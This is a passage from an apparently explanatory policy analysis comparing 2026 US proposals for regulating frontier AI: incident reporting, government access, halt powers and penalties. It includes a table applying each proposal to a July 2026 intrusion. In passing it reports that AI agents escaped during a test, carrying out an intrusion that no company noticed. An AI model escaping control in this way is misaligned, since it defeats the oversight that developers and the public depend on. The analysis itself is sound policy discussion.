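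Neither chamber appears to have voted on any of these bills since. On December 4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, wrote that no federal law requires companies to evaluate a model's risks before release. Its proposed *AI Threat Prevention Act* would require independent safety tests and ban the most dangerous systems.

### The arguments over binding powers

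Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, argued for binding rules by asking whether companies heading for the biggest stock market launches in history would regulate themselves or maximize the value of their shares. OpenAI said that same day that it would delay its launch until it could "make confident safety decisions", which is some evidence against his argument. But a company can reverse such a decision whenever it likes, and its competitors don't have to follow.

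Compulsion also has some Republican support. Citing national security, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called that day for mandatory testing of models before release.

Two think tanks also want the government to do more. In an August commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Mehta blames frontier companies' cybersecurity as well as the regulatory structure. On that view, a law that covered only the models would leave the companies' security unaddressed. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) argues that the government must evaluate the systemic failures as a step toward regulation. One practical advantage of an investigation is that congressional committees can already issue subpoenas.

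In November, Amodei set out a more ambitious plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside frontier companies, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but under his plan a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The evaluators would have helped most in July, because an outside evaluator working at OpenAI could have heard about the June 27 alarm without waiting for OpenAI to decide it was reportable. The power to block training might not have applied, since the agents escaped during a test.

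Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture is when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests, for example through rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic could pay for risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a startup could. Lawmakers can limit this advantage by applying the rules only to large developers, as New York and California do with their fines. The charge applies at least as well to the accord, since companies that meet regularly to set their own standards have even more influence over the rules.

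Cruz objected mainly that Warner's bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". Commerce's treatment of Anthropic in June supports his objection. The department issued an export control directive citing an undisclosed national security concern, which later turned out to be a narrow finding about getting around the model's safeguards, according to the Office of Sen. Warner (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it had to disable both models worldwide. The company and the department negotiated a settlement privately over the next eighteen days.

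But Commerce did this with powers it already had, so refusing to pass a new law doesn't prevent a repeat. A narrower law might, if it required written reasons, expiry dates and quick review by a court. The FRONTIER Act requires written reasons and expiry dates for final orders. Judges would also need technical evidence on short notice, which CAISI could provide. Requiring a judge to approve every order in advance would be harder to defend, because agents can do a great deal of damage while lawyers prepare for a hearing.

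Cruz also said that Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". Warner was indeed asking the Senate to pass an unnumbered bill in one afternoon. But this is a weak argument for the existing arrangements, because the administration's testing framework is secret and Trump presented the accord after a private lunch. Schatz suggested taking up the issue after the election, or sooner if a catastrophe happened first.

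Cruz described AI development as an economic and ideological race with China, while Warner says the US can strengthen AI safety without losing that race, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). How much a binding power would slow US developers depends on the power. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 69 days after its limited release of GPT-5.6, so 45 days of government access would take up about two-thirds of that time, although the company could run its own tests during the access period. An incident report takes an employee a few hours and doesn't delay a release. Competition with China is therefore a fair reason to shorten the access period but a poor reason to oppose incident reporting.

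The dispute over state laws may matter more in an incident. Cruz wants any federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". If Congress adopted Warner's 30-day deadline and overrode the state laws, most reports could arrive later than under the laws of New York and Illinois.

### What each option would have changed in July

The table shows how the proposals would have applied to the July 2026 intrusion, assuming that it qualified and that deadlines ran from July 20. A dash means published descriptions mention no such provision.

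| Option | Notice | Access | Halt | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | To the company's own board committee | Outside auditor or evaluator | — | None |
| Warner's September bill | By August 19, or July 23 for an imminent national security threat | Board sees models 45 days before release | — | Standards are enforceable, amount unreported |
| Warner's July bill | Voluntary | NSA sees models 21 days before release | — | At least $100,000 a day |
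| House "kill switch" bill | — | — | Homeland Security could order a shutdown | — |
| FRONTIER Act | By July 23 | Independent evaluators | Commerce could suspend even internal use, if catastrophe was imminent | — |
| Great American AI Act draft | By August 4 | Mostly through voluntary work with CAISI | — | — |
| Amodei's plan | Evaluators inside the company could see trouble directly | Outside testing | Government could block risky training | — |

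As with the state laws, none of the reporting deadlines would have produced a report in time, and nobody could have ordered a halt to an intrusion that neither company had noticed. Warner's security standards and Amodei's resident evaluators would have had the best chance of preventing it, because both would have applied while OpenAI was still deciding whether to restart its tests.
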